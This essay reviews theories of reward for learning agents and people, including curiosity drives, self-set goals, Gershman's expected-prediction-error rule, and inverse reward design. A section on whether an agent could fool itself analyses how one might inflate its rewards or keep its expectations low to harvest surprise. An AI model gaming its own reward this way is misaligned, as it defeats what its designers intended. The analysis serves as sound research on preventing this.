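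Food takes time to digest, but animals find it rewarding as soon as they taste it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a food will reduce the drive. This explains why people like artificial sweeteners, since the brain overestimates how much they will reduce the drive. The assumption also fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths but not one that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. It fits less well with the experiment in which rodents learned to prefer a flavour when glucose went directly to the gut.

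A wrong estimate can keep an animal eating when it is full. Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a constant T to the reward for very tasty food. If a portion supplies K units of energy and the drive is the square of the deviation, adding T has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/2K, which is 2 units when K = 2 and T = 8. Simulated agents given tasty food settled above their setpoint, while those given ordinary food settled at it. The model describes overeating more than it explains it, because T stands for whatever makes the food so attractive.

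Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory applies only to needs that the body regulates. It doesn't cover the desire for company or novelty, or explain why parents sometimes sacrifice their own bodily stability for their young. An agent driven only by needs like hunger and thirst also has little to do once they are met. If a robot has a full battery and is at the right temperature, any change reduces its reward, so it should stay beside its charger unless it expects trouble. A homeostatic agent therefore seems to need some curiosity as well. And in a simulator that restores the body after death, dying could be the quickest way to satisfy a need.

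### Which drive explores best?

Gruaz and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated worlds made of corridors and rooms. Some rooms were easy to enter and hard to leave, some had exits to many distant places, and in others actions had random results. They measured how quickly an agent discovered every place, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it kept visiting the whole world. The four rewards already described did as follows:

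| Reward | What it was good for | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Visiting everywhere evenly | Agents headed for new places before trying every action in old ones, and so missed side branches |
| Information gain | Discovering places and learning an accurate model | Agents tried every action, which often took them into rooms that were hard to leave; once they had nothing left to learn, they moved at random |
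| Surprise | Much the same as information gain, but usually less effective | Agents ended up spending much of their time in the random room |
| Empowerment | Staying where there are many exits, given a correct map | Agents avoided places they didn't know |

The ranking of the rewards changed with the layout. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovering places when they formed a long line with many ways of falling back into one room, but among the worst when they branched like a tree.

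This affects what experiments on people can show. Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that novelty explained human exploration best, and *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) cites that finding in arguing that novelty and surprise are two points on one continuous scale. But the people in the experiment explored a world very much like the long line, so Gruaz and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment in a world with branches.

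The best evidence that a few drives could be enough is that an equal mix of two, novelty and information gain, came close to the best score on all three measures in all 135 types of world tested. The study also tested whether such exploration helps an agent find an extrinsic reward. Information gain worked best when the reward was there from the start, or when it appeared later and the agent was told where. Novelty worked best when the reward appeared later unannounced, because the agent was still revisiting places. A mix of three parts information gain to one part novelty was close to the best in all three cases.

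*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) likewise found that information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty, both in small worlds and with Dreamer, an agent that learns its world model with neural networks.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* suggests that a separate novelty reward may be unnecessary. An agent can keep making learning progress only if it keeps meeting things its model doesn't yet capture, so lasting progress already implies novelty. This hypothesis seems right as long as there is something to learn. In the simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, novelty was most useful for keeping agents moving once there was nothing left to learn, when a reward might still turn up somewhere they already knew.

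These worlds had only 100 places, and the agents had perfect memory and planned efficiently. Gruaz and colleagues also tuned how randomly the agents acted, separately for each combination of reward, measure and type of world. A robot in a city can't visit every place even once, so the same mix might do much worse there.

### Who picks the drives?

Even the successful mix combines two components using a weight that somebody chose. Adding hunger makes the choice harder, because none of these formulas specifies how much a new room is worth relative to a unit of glucose. Homeostatic reward also needs setpoints, and learning progress needs a rule for which situations are similar and how far back to compare. An objector can therefore argue that the drives only shift the designer's problem from writing a reward function to choosing these weights, setpoints and rules.

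Defenders can reply that evolution or a designer has to make the choice only once. Barto and colleagues argue that evolution would have built in curiosity because suitably cautious exploration helps an animal find food and escape danger when it needs to. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution could set the constants and setpoints in their formula. Choosing a handful of numbers would be far less work for a designer than writing a new reward for every task.

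This is a good explanation of where drives come from, but it makes the view depend on an outer search. Drives are then one possible solution to the optimal reward problem, and whether a few general ones are the best solution is an empirical question. The results from combining novelty and information gain support the view that they are. The searches by Singh and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues count against it, because they found rewards fitted to particular worlds, such as a reward for opening boxes and a novelty bonus that ended once the agent had found the goal. How well a fixed set of drives works also depends on how closely the current world matches the one they were chosen for, as the taste for sugar shows.

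Whether a few drives are enough also depends on what the agent is for. If the can-collecting robot had curiosity and a need to keep its battery charged, but no longer got +1 for each can, it would probably map the office, try all the doors and learn exactly what happens when it grips a can. After that it would have no reason to pick up another one. To get the office cleaned, someone would have to restore the reward for cans and decide how much it should count relative to exploration.

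## The view that choosing what to pursue is part of intelligence

A designer decides what the can-collecting robot should pursue. People, however, seem to decide this for themselves throughout their lives, and some do it better than others. This suggests that choosing what to pursue is an ability in its own right, as much a part of intelligence as planning or memory.

Suppose a baker opens a shop. She could track how many customers come in, how many loaves are left at closing time, what people write about her online, or how many hours she sleeps. At first she tries to get as many customers as possible. Half-price pastries bring in crowds but lose money, so she starts watching her weekly profit instead. Two years later the shop is doing well, but she is sleeping four hours a night. She drops her plan for a second shop because she would rather spend her evenings with her children.

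The argument from cases like this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The world offers countless signals that an animal or machine could measure and try to raise.
2. Nothing in the world marks any of these signals as the reward.
3. Capable beings select which signals to pursue, and revise their selection as they learn.
4. Selecting well takes knowledge.
5. So choosing what to pursue is part of intelligence.

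The psychologists Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, argue that nothing in the environment labels a stimulus as a reward. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain as sensations, like any other input, so "stimulus value must be inferred by the agent, not conferred by the world". *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) likewise notes that the environment provides no evaluation even of food or drink.

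But evolution has marked some bodily signals as good or bad. Hunger is unpleasant even for a newborn, who has not chosen any goals. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs but doubt that it explains the rest of human motivation. A hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian, whose commitment did not come from evolution even if the taste for meat did.

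### Choosing a measure and choosing an end

The baker changed her mind twice. She had wanted a viable shop all along, so switching from customers to profit replaced a poor measure of that goal. When she gave up the second shop, she seems to have changed the goal itself.

A weak version of the view is that choosing good measures (proxies) for a standard one already has is a skill. This version covers only the switch to profit. A strong version is that choosing one's ultimate ends is a skill too.

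The premises support the weak version well. The baker needed to know what pastries cost before she could see that a full shop might be losing money. The searches for reward functions also show that choosing a proxy is hard, since even experts' rewards could often be improved. Silver and colleagues could accept the weak version without giving up "reward is enough", since they regard choosing subgoals as part of maximising a given reward.

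The word "well" in the fourth premise is a problem for the strong version. A proxy is good if it leads to what it stands for, but an ultimate end doesn't stand for anything else, so it can't be judged this way. The philosopher David Hume concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", which would mean that knowledge can improve the baker's methods but can't settle whether she should care about her children or a second shop. The premises show that people select their ends and that knowledge affects the selection, but not that one selection of ultimate ends can be more intelligent than another.

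### Agents that set themselves goals

Researchers have built many agents that choose their own goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys these agents and calls them "autotelic", from the Greek words for "self" and "end". An autotelic agent gets its reward for achieving a goal it has set, whereas a curiosity-driven agent gets its reward for what it finds out.

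A goal in this sense consists of a compact description, such as a target position for a block or the sentence "grow any blue object", and a reward function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. For a target position, the reward might be 1 if the block is within a centimetre of the target and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot arm sets itself the goal of pushing a red block to the left edge of a table. The block stops in the middle, so the reward is 0. The arm then reevaluates the attempt as if the middle had been the goal. Under that goal the attempt succeeded, so the arm has learned how to push a block to the middle. Colas and colleagues call this learning by hindsight and think it explains much of the recent interest in agents that set their own goals, because it makes failed attempts useful.

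A fully autotelic agent has to learn four things besides how to reach its goals: how to describe goals, which goals are possible, which one to try next, and how to recognise success. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic if it chooses which goal to try next, even when a programmer has supplied the other three, so a simple autotelic agent only chooses among goals that the programmer defined.

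Whether an agent defines its own reward function can depend on where one draws the agent's boundary. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, selects a mix of intrinsic and extrinsic reward at the start of each training episode. Its designers described this as a technique for shaping the agent's reward from outside. Colas and colleagues point out that if one counts the selecting mechanism as part of the agent, then the agent defines its own reward function.

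It is also hard to say when such an agent has chosen good goals. Researchers can measure how much of a maze it visits or test it on goals it never practised, but then they have decided what is worth visiting or testing. Colas and colleagues accept that people will have to judge these agents partly by whether the agents' behaviour seems interesting to them.

### Subproblems that respect the original reward

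Sutton has proposed a design in which an agent sets its own subproblems throughout its life. The design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the lift, and stop when you get there". According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract of one of Sutton's lectures, the agent repeatedly goes through five steps:

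1. It constructs a new feature, meaning some property of its situation.
2. It sets itself the subtask of attaining that feature.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it uses the option.
5. It plans with that model.

An agent could set itself the subtask of reaching a place by the shortest path, but that path may bring negative rewards. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sutton, Machado and colleagues compared two ways of setting a subtask in a small world with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of +1 for reaching a goal in the other. The direct route to the doorway crosses a field where every step gives a reward of −1, while a longer route avoids the field.

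An agent whose subtask is only to reach the doorway as quickly as possible learns to cross the field. If the subtask also counts the original rewards along the way, the agent learns to go around the field. Planning with the option that goes around was much faster than planning with single steps alone. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower than planning with single steps, probably because the best overall route rarely crosses the field.

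The subtask still needs something to set it apart from the main task. Sutton and colleagues add a bonus for stopping where the chosen feature is present:

stopping value = estimated value of the state + (high weight − current weight) × feature

The weight is how much the feature currently adds to the agent's estimate of future reward. Suppose the can-collecting robot has learned that being in the meeting room is usually worth 1, but is worth 6 just after a meeting, when there are cans on the table. On a day without meetings, it can practise getting there with a bonus of 6 − 1 = 5. The ordinary rewards still apply, including the −3 for a dead battery, so the robot learns a route that doesn't drain its battery. When a meeting ends, it already knows how to get to the room. A separate subtask would be pointless if the room were always worth the same.

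OaK therefore illustrates the weak version of the view. The agent decides which features are worth attaining and can keep finding new ones, but every subtask includes the agent's original reward. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton calls having a goal "the essence of intelligence" but also says "The reward function is arbitrary". For a chess player the reward is winning, and for a squirrel it may be nuts. Sutton would add a component for understanding the environment better, but that would also be built in.

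Some researchers doubt that anyone needs to design this process. On the podcast TalkRL, just after Sutton's 2025 lecture, Jake Beck said it was odd that Sutton warned against building in structure and then proposed so much of it. Beck and Alex Goldie expected a system with enough memory and varied training to learn such abilities on its own. Beck cited language models, which can learn from examples in their input without any change to their parameters.

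OaK is still mainly a research plan, and some parts of it, such as how to generate good new features, have no settled method. In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

### Lawyers, taxi drivers and a spiral on the floor

Juechems and Summerfield think that people choose a goal first and that the reward follows from it. They extend the homeostatic theory of Keramati and Gutkin from bodily setpoints to acquired ones, such as a level of savings or a professional status. The reward for any event is then how much closer the event brings the person to their goals.

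Their example is a student choosing a career. A planner that maximised reward would have to compare an impossibly large number of futures. A real student is more likely to decide to become a lawyer and then do whatever reduces the distance to that goal, such as studying for exams instead of going out. This plausibly describes how people cope with long plans, but it doesn't explain how the student chose law.

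Some of their evidence comes from an experiment in which people managed a virtual zoo. Earnings depended on the number of the scarcer animal, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2. People's choices depended about equally on how many animals were on offer and on how unbalanced the zoo was. That fits the theory, but the experimenters had made balance profitable, so it doesn't show that people set such targets for themselves.

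New York taxi drivers are a better example, because nobody imposed a target on them. A 1997 study found that they tended to stop work once they had earned a fixed amount, even on busy days. This supports the premise that people choose which signals to pursue, but it also shows that they can choose poorly, since a driver with a daily target stops early on the most profitable days.

Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, studied goal setting in four- and five-year-olds. In one experiment, some pencils on a wall were within easy reach and others were so high that a child had to jump for them. Most children took an easy one when an adult asked for a pencil, but they tended to jump for a high one when the adult suggested playing a game to get it. In another experiment, a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children told to fetch the stickers all walked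 straight to the box, while most of those told to play followed the spiral.

The children still avoided wasting effort. A child who has decided to follow the spiral does so efficiently, and the extra distance is wasted only if the child just wants stickers. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes adults who do the same on a larger scale, such as Bruce Masters, who held a Guinness World Record for visiting 46,495 pubs. Such a goal may be arbitrary, but reaching it takes persistence and planning.

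These experiments support the claim that people, even young children, adopt goals that nobody has given them in detail. Gershman suggests that jumping and following a spiral give children information about their own skills, while Chu and Schulz suggest more generally that such play may help learning in the long run. But the experiments don't show where the goals come from, because a child with a built-in liking for learning progress, or just for jumping, would behave the same way.

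### A rule for choosing goals

In a December 2025 paper, Gershman proposes a general rule for how an agent could choose its own reward function. The proposal has two levels. On the lower level, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the goal, g, is one of its possible states. The reward is 1 in that state and 0 in all others. On the upper level, each action is a choice of goal, which determines the lower level's reward function.

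The upper level needs a value function too, so that the agent can tell which goals are worth choosing. Gershman calls this a subjective function because it depends on the agent's condition. Reaching the top of the same climbing wall could score highly for a beginner and poorly for an expert.

Gershman's scheme goes further than OaK because it changes the reward itself. In OaK, an option changes how the agent behaves for a while but leaves the overall reward the same. The paper compares the change in reward to having a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding.

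Any rule could serve as a subjective function, so Gershman lists five things that a good one should do:

- It should lead the agent to cover a wide range of goals instead of going round in a small loop.
- It should expand that range efficiently, by favouring goals within reach and moving on once the agent has achieved them.
- It should reuse calculations that the agent already makes on the lower level.
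- It should be hard to satisfy by self-deception, for instance by finding everything rewarding.
- It should not depend much on how the designer describes the agent's state, such as whether the description includes hunger.

Maximising value alone fails the first test, because the agent would repeatedly choose the nearest easy goal. Gershman's alternative is expected prediction error, which favours goals that turn out better than the agent expects.

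Write V for the return that the agent will really get on average if it pursues a goal with its current policy, and V̂ for its estimate of that return. Expected prediction error, U, is the average discounted sum of the agent's prediction errors, δ, from now on. Writing out the sum gives

```
δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …
   = [r₀ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV̂(s₂) − V̂(s₁)] + …
   = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V̂(s₀)
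```

The middle terms cancel, as they did in potential-based reward shaping. What remains is the actual return minus the initial estimate, so on average

U = V − V̂

For the cancellation to work, the estimates have to stay bounded and must not change while the agent adds up the errors.

As with shaping, subtracting V̂ doesn't change the best policy for a given goal. Once the agent has chosen a goal, V̂ at the starting point is a fixed number, so the policy that maximises U also maximises V. But V̂ differs between goals, so subtracting it changes which goal the agent chooses.

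### A mastered goal, a reachable goal and an impossible one

Suppose a robot in an office corridor can choose between three goals. Reaching the chosen goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The charger is one move away, and the robot has been there hundreds of times. The supply cupboard is two moves away. The robot now knows the route but has been there only a few times, so its value estimate is still low. The server room is locked.

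| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | U = V − V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Supply cupboard | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| Server room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximised value would always go to the charger, but one using Gershman's rule chooses the cupboard. If its estimate is 0.5 at the halfway point and 1 on arrival, the two moves produce prediction errors of 0.25 and 0.4. Discounting the second gives a total of 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.61, as in the table. After enough visits the estimate reaches 0.81, U falls to zero, and the robot has no reason to choose the cupboard. If it had wrongly estimated the server room at 0.3, U would be −0.3 and the robot would avoid it.

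Gershman also considers a mixture, in which the agent maximises αV + (1 − α)U, or equivalently V − (1 − α)V̂. The agent then has some reason to prefer better outcomes even when nothing surprises it any more, but it avoids repetition only while it has something left to learn. With α = 0.2, the cupboard scores 0.65 at first and the charger 0.18. Once the robot has mastered both, the cupboard's score falls to 0.16, below the charger's 0.18, so the robot returns to the charger and keeps choosing it.

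A bigger difficulty is that the robot doesn't know V. If it knew that the cupboard was worth 0.81, it could correct its estimate, and U would disappear. It therefore has to predict that its estimate is too low without knowing the right value. It might do this by noticing that its recent errors on similar goals were mostly positive, but the formula doesn't specify a method.

The problem is worst for goals that the robot has never reached. Suppose a stiff door would open if the robot learned to push harder. Under the robot's current policy, the true and estimated values of getting through are both 0, so the stiff door looks the same as the locked one. Gershman expects the agent to keep selecting goals that it doesn't yet know how to achieve. That would follow if V were the value the robot could reach after practice, but then the robot would have to predict how much it will improve.

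Gershman acknowledges that the framework is "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm". Nobody yet knows which settings lead to good coverage or whether the method can handle a vast range of goals. Gershman's claim that the rule meets all five criteria therefore rests on argument rather than results from a working agent. The paper gives a reason for four of the criteria but no separate reason for the claim that the rule doesn't depend much on how the designer describes the state. That claim is doubtful because V̂ depends on what the description includes.

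### Does the rule fit how people behave?

The rule predicts that a goal loses its appeal once someone reaches it. Gershman cites evidence that lottery winners are generally no happier than other people, and that a food becomes less pleasant when someone eats it repeatedly. In a gambling task, people's recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy they said they were. People also tend to prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower, which makes sense if they enjoy improvement as well as income.

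These findings suggest that people value pleasant surprises, but other theories predict many of the same findings. For example, a homeostatic agent also loses interest in food as it gets full. And people's happiness after a gamble doesn't show how they choose goals.

The evidence about seeking and avoiding information is harder to interpret. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. Gershman attributes the avoidance to optimism, because when V̂ is above V, accurate news will bring negative errors, so people put it off. Pigeons, however, chose an option that gave food half the time over one that always did, provided that a coloured light signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman attributes this preference to pessimism, since an animal that underestimates its prospects can expect good news.

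A theory that can explain both seeking and avoiding information by changing V̂ risks fitting any result. The pigeon case has some independent support, though. Gershman argues that a long delay between light and food makes the food's value harder to estimate, which lowers the estimate, and pigeons do prefer the worse option mainly when the delay is long. A stronger test would measure people's expectations first and then predict which goals they choose.

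### Could an agent fool itself?

An agent that can choose its own reward function might choose one that makes it blissfully happy whatever happens. Gershman argues that the bliss wouldn't last. Suppose the robot adopts a function that gives a reward of 1 at every step, wherever the robot is. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the robot's estimate starts at 0, U is 10 at first, but it falls to zero as the robot learns to expect the reward.

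This works only if the robot can't keep raising its own reward. If it switches to a reward of 2 per step, the true value becomes 20 while its old estimate is 10, so it gains 10 again. In Gershman's basic version this can't happen, because each goal gives a reward of exactly 1 in a single state. But the paper suggests extending the method to more flexible reward functions, and a designer would then have to limit how large the rewards can be.

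Even the basic version lets the robot earn surprise from trivial goals. The robot could choose to stand on the next floor tile, then on the one after that. If its estimate for every untried goal starts at zero, each tile gives U = 0.9, and a large office has thousands of them. A robot that generalises would soon expect to reach any neighbouring tile, and the surprise would fade. So how well the rule resists trivial goals depends on how well the agent generalises from one goal to another.

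The agent could also gain by keeping its expectations low. Since U = V − V̂, a robot that has mastered the route to the cupboard but somehow keeps its estimate at 0.2 would get a surprise of 0.61 on every visit. Gershman replies that an agent which inflates its errors by learning more slowly will lose value. This is true if slow learning also makes its behaviour worse. But the best route to the cupboard is the same whatever the estimate, so a robot that already knows the route loses nothing by underrating it. The mixed rule gives these scores:

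| Weight α on value | Accurate estimate (0.81) | Estimate kept at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

An agent benefits from low expectations unless α is 1, in which case it is just maximising value again. For example, a student who expects to fail every exam but passes them all is pleasantly surprised each time. Gershman partly anticipates this problem in a footnote, suggesting that people may differ in α and that this could determine how prone they are to self-deception.

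Whether a machine could exploit this depends on what it controls. In Gershman's scheme, the agent chooses only its goals, and a fixed learning rule moves V̂ towards V, so the agent can't directly lower its estimates. It could still lower them indirectly, for instance by neglecting a goal until it forgets how well it used to do. The scheme is therefore fairly good at stopping an agent from inflating its rewards, but it stops the agent from deflating its expectations only if something other than the part that chooses goals keeps the estimates accurate.

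### Is the chosen reward a fixed reward in disguise?

A sceptic can object that an agent with two levels doesn't really choose its reward. The sceptic treats the robot's current goal and all its estimates as part of its state, along with its position. Adopting the cupboard as a goal is then an action, like moving left. The reward at each step is the prediction error, and the rule for calculating it never changes. Described this way, the robot has a single built-in preference for outcomes better than it predicted, and it picks goals that satisfy that preference.

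Gershman accepts that anyone can rewrite a two-level process like this, but defends the two levels on practical grounds. In a building with 100 places, any of which can be a goal, there are 10,000 combinations of place and goal, even before counting the estimates. Once the agent has chosen a goal, it only has to consider the 100 places. But it may persist with a bad goal. People do this too, and Gershman suggests that it can be useful when many goals compete for attention.

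Juechems and Summerfield question whether so much belongs in the environment. It is natural enough to treat an empty stomach as part of the world the decision-maker faces, but much less natural to treat a person's moods or moral convictions that way. This is a fair point about psychology, but it doesn't affect the mathematics, which allows the "agent" to be as small a component as one likes.

A better reply is that this rewriting proves little because it is so easy to do. A company whose board sets targets for its staff can also be described as a single system with one fixed objective. It still matters who sets the targets, because replacing the board would change them and retraining the staff would not. Silver and colleagues accept that for any behaviour there is some reward that can encode it, so being able to describe an agent this way can't show that it has only one real goal.

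The objection succeeds against anyone who takes the two-level design as proof of the strong version. The design shows how an agent could change its goals as it learns, but not that the agent has chosen its ultimate goals, because the preference for positive surprise was there from the start.

### What judges the choice?

A choice of reward seems to be good only by some further standard, which could itself be good or bad. Juechems and Summerfield run into this problem at the end of their paper. If people choose goals for the reward they bring, and reward is just progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. They suggest that some goals are ways to meet basic needs and that others come from friends or advertising, and they think the process is probably "at least partly arbitrary". But if a choice is arbitrary, skill cannot improve it.

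Training an agent to choose what to pursue raises a related problem. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander argues that designing learning agents is part of human intelligence, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to do it too. One could reward a parent agent for designing child agents, but if the reward ignores how good the children are, the parent will produce lots of simple ones as fast as it can. So someone must first decide how to measure the quality of a child agent. Likewise, an agent that learns to choose rewards can't improve without some score for its choices.

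One reply is to stop the regress at something fixed, such as expected prediction error or evolutionary fitness. This is a good way to build an agent, and it leaves plenty of room for skill in choosing everything below the fixed point. But this reply gives up the strong version of the view, because the agent doesn't choose the fixed point.

Another reply is that people can correct their goals without a final standard. A student who wants to be a lawyer because of courtroom dramas may lose interest after a month in a law office. The baker noticed that a second shop would take up the evenings she cared about. Both needed accurate beliefs and the ability to notice that two of their aims conflicted, but not a theory of what ultimately matters. Some people are clearly better at this than others.

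This seems to be the most defensible position between the weak version and the strong one. It treats revising one's ends as a real skill, but one that works only on ends a person already has. Suppose someone wants above all to visit as many pubs as possible, knows exactly what that involves, and has no other aim that it frustrates. Checking for false beliefs and conflicting aims would find nothing to correct. Anyone who called that choice unintelligent would have to hold that some things are worth pursuing whether or not anyone wants them, and that a person's rewards can be misleading evidence about what those things are.

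## The view that rewards are evidence about what matters

On the evidence view, the agent is trying to increase some quantity that it can't observe, and each reward is only evidence about that quantity. A reward is like a thermometer reading, which is evidence about how warm a room is. Someone who wants a warm room gains nothing by holding the thermometer over a candle.

An ordinary can-collecting robot that gets +1 for each can treats that reward as its only goal. If it instead treated the reward as evidence about what matters, it might infer that somebody wants a tidy office, and leave alone a can that a visitor is still drinking from.

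Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave an early decision rule for such an agent. The agent has several candidate utility functions, which score whole histories of actions and observations, and a probability for each candidate. As the LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent weighs each possible future using the probabilities it would have if that future came about:

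value of an action = Σ P(history | action) × [Σ P(candidate | history) × candidate's score for that history]

Suppose the robot has time for one job. It assigns a 60% chance to people wanting the cans collected and a 40% chance to their wanting the bottles collected. The right job is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If it collects the cans without asking, it can expect 6. If asking lowers the value by 1, it can expect 10 − 1 = 9 by asking first, so it asks. A robot with a fixed reward for collecting cans would have no reason to ask.

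The rule doesn't specify how a history should change the probabilities. That depends on what the agent takes as evidence, which could be a reward function someone wrote or how someone behaves.

### A reward written by someone who forgot about lava

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind. Their example is a robot whose designer expects it to cross grass and dirt, and which later meets lava. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the situations she considered:

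P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in the training world)

The constant β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer what she probably wants from the reward she wrote and the world she wrote it for.

For example, suppose a designer has one training map, on which a robot can reach its target by crossing two squares of grass or by going around them over four squares of dirt. Her reward function gives −1 for every square and another −2 if the square is grass. The robot takes the dirt path, as she hoped. She never thought about lava, so her rule happens to give it −1, the same as dirt.

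Suppose the true reward is −1 for dirt, −3 or −1 for grass, and −11, −1 or +9 for lava. That makes six candidates for the true reward, all equally likely at first, and the designer could have written any of them. Three would send the robot over dirt and three over grass. For simplicity, the robot always takes the best route under the written reward, and β is 1.

If grass is truly worth −3, the dirt path has a true return of −4 and the grass path −6. The probability that she would write exactly what she wrote is then

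e⁻⁴ / (3e⁻⁴ + 3e⁻⁶) = 0.29

If grass is truly worth −1, the grass path has a return of −2 and the probability is

e⁻⁴ / (3e⁻⁴ + 3e⁻²) = 0.04

Lava appears in neither calculation, because the map has none. As the candidates started out equally likely, the robot's new beliefs are:

| | Lava −11 | Lava −1 | Lava +9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Grass −1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

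The robot is now 88% sure that grass is bad and has learned nothing about lava, even though the written reward gives lava an exact number.

Now the robot has to choose between two squares of lava and six squares of dirt. A robot that takes the reward literally compares −2 with −6 and walks into the lava. A robot that uses its average belief does the same, because the three values for lava average −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the average discards the uncertainty the robot has computed. Their robot instead draws samples from its beliefs and plans for the worst of them. The worst case for the lava here is −22, so the robot takes the dirt.

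In their simulations, the robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took their reward function literally. This held even when they had no lava detector and received 50 raw numbers for each square. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because it could label lava as a target.

The same reasoning helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training later disagreed. The robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer's reward was really about, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

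The drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. It would do better to ask its designer for more information. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the system ask the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions whose answers would be most informative. This did substantially better in new environments than inference from a single written reward function.

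Inverse reward design reverses the optimal reward problem. Someone who knew how long the agent in Sorg's experiment lived and how it learned could have made sense of the reward that penalised fish. Inverse reward design gives the robot similar background knowledge, but uses it to allow for the designer's limits.

### Paperclips and staples

People also reveal what they want by what they do. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has a reason to learn what the human wants and the human has a reason to teach it.

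In one example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later.

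Choosing staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), and choosing one of each gives 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

In a simulated navigation task, demonstrations designed to teach a robot worked better than demonstrations that collected the most reward. The reward-collecting demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map, whereas the teacher visited both good areas. This result is a problem for methods that assume people always demonstrate the most rewarding behaviour.

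The results also depended on how competent the robot assumed the human to be. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, while one that expected perfect behaviour struggled to distinguish between the many reward functions that would lead to the same path. An assumption in between worked best. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a way to solve larger versions of the game and to relax the assumption that the human is rational.

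### Sugar as misleading evidence

These proposals are for machines, but a May 2026 talk by de Font-Reaulx, *Evidentialism about Reward*, applied the idea to people and animals. It starts from what de Font-Reaulx calls the puzzle of reward. Whatever corresponds to reward in us is supposed to provide learning signals, which means it should be simple enough to be innate, but it is also supposed to be what we are ultimately trying to get.

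Nativists identify reward with innate signals from things like food, sex and injury. Such signals are well suited to teaching. But if they are also the goal, science and love are just ways of collecting them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Compulsive doomscrolling is a bit like pressing such a button, and De Font-Reaulx points out that we regard it as pathological and that people can resist it when they think about it.

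The objection about science is weaker against nativists who, like Barto, count curiosity as an innate reward. The button case is harder for them to answer, because a button could produce a curiosity signal too.

The alternative is to identify reward with achieving acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. Juechems and Summerfield hold a view like this. De Font-Reaulx objects that people presumably learn such goals, and learning already requires something to aim at. Proving a theorem also plays a very different role in the mind from tasting something sweet.

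De Font-Reaulx's solution is to separate the signals we learn from and the target we learn about. The signals inform us about a hidden quantity called basic value, which is the real target. De Font-Reaulx compares this to vision, where signals from the retina inform us about how far away an object is, but we perceive the object and not the retina. Other information can correct either kind of signal. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

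De Font-Reaulx's view also offers a way around the regress of standards, a problem that *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) raises too. On this view, the target stays fixed and only our estimates of it change.

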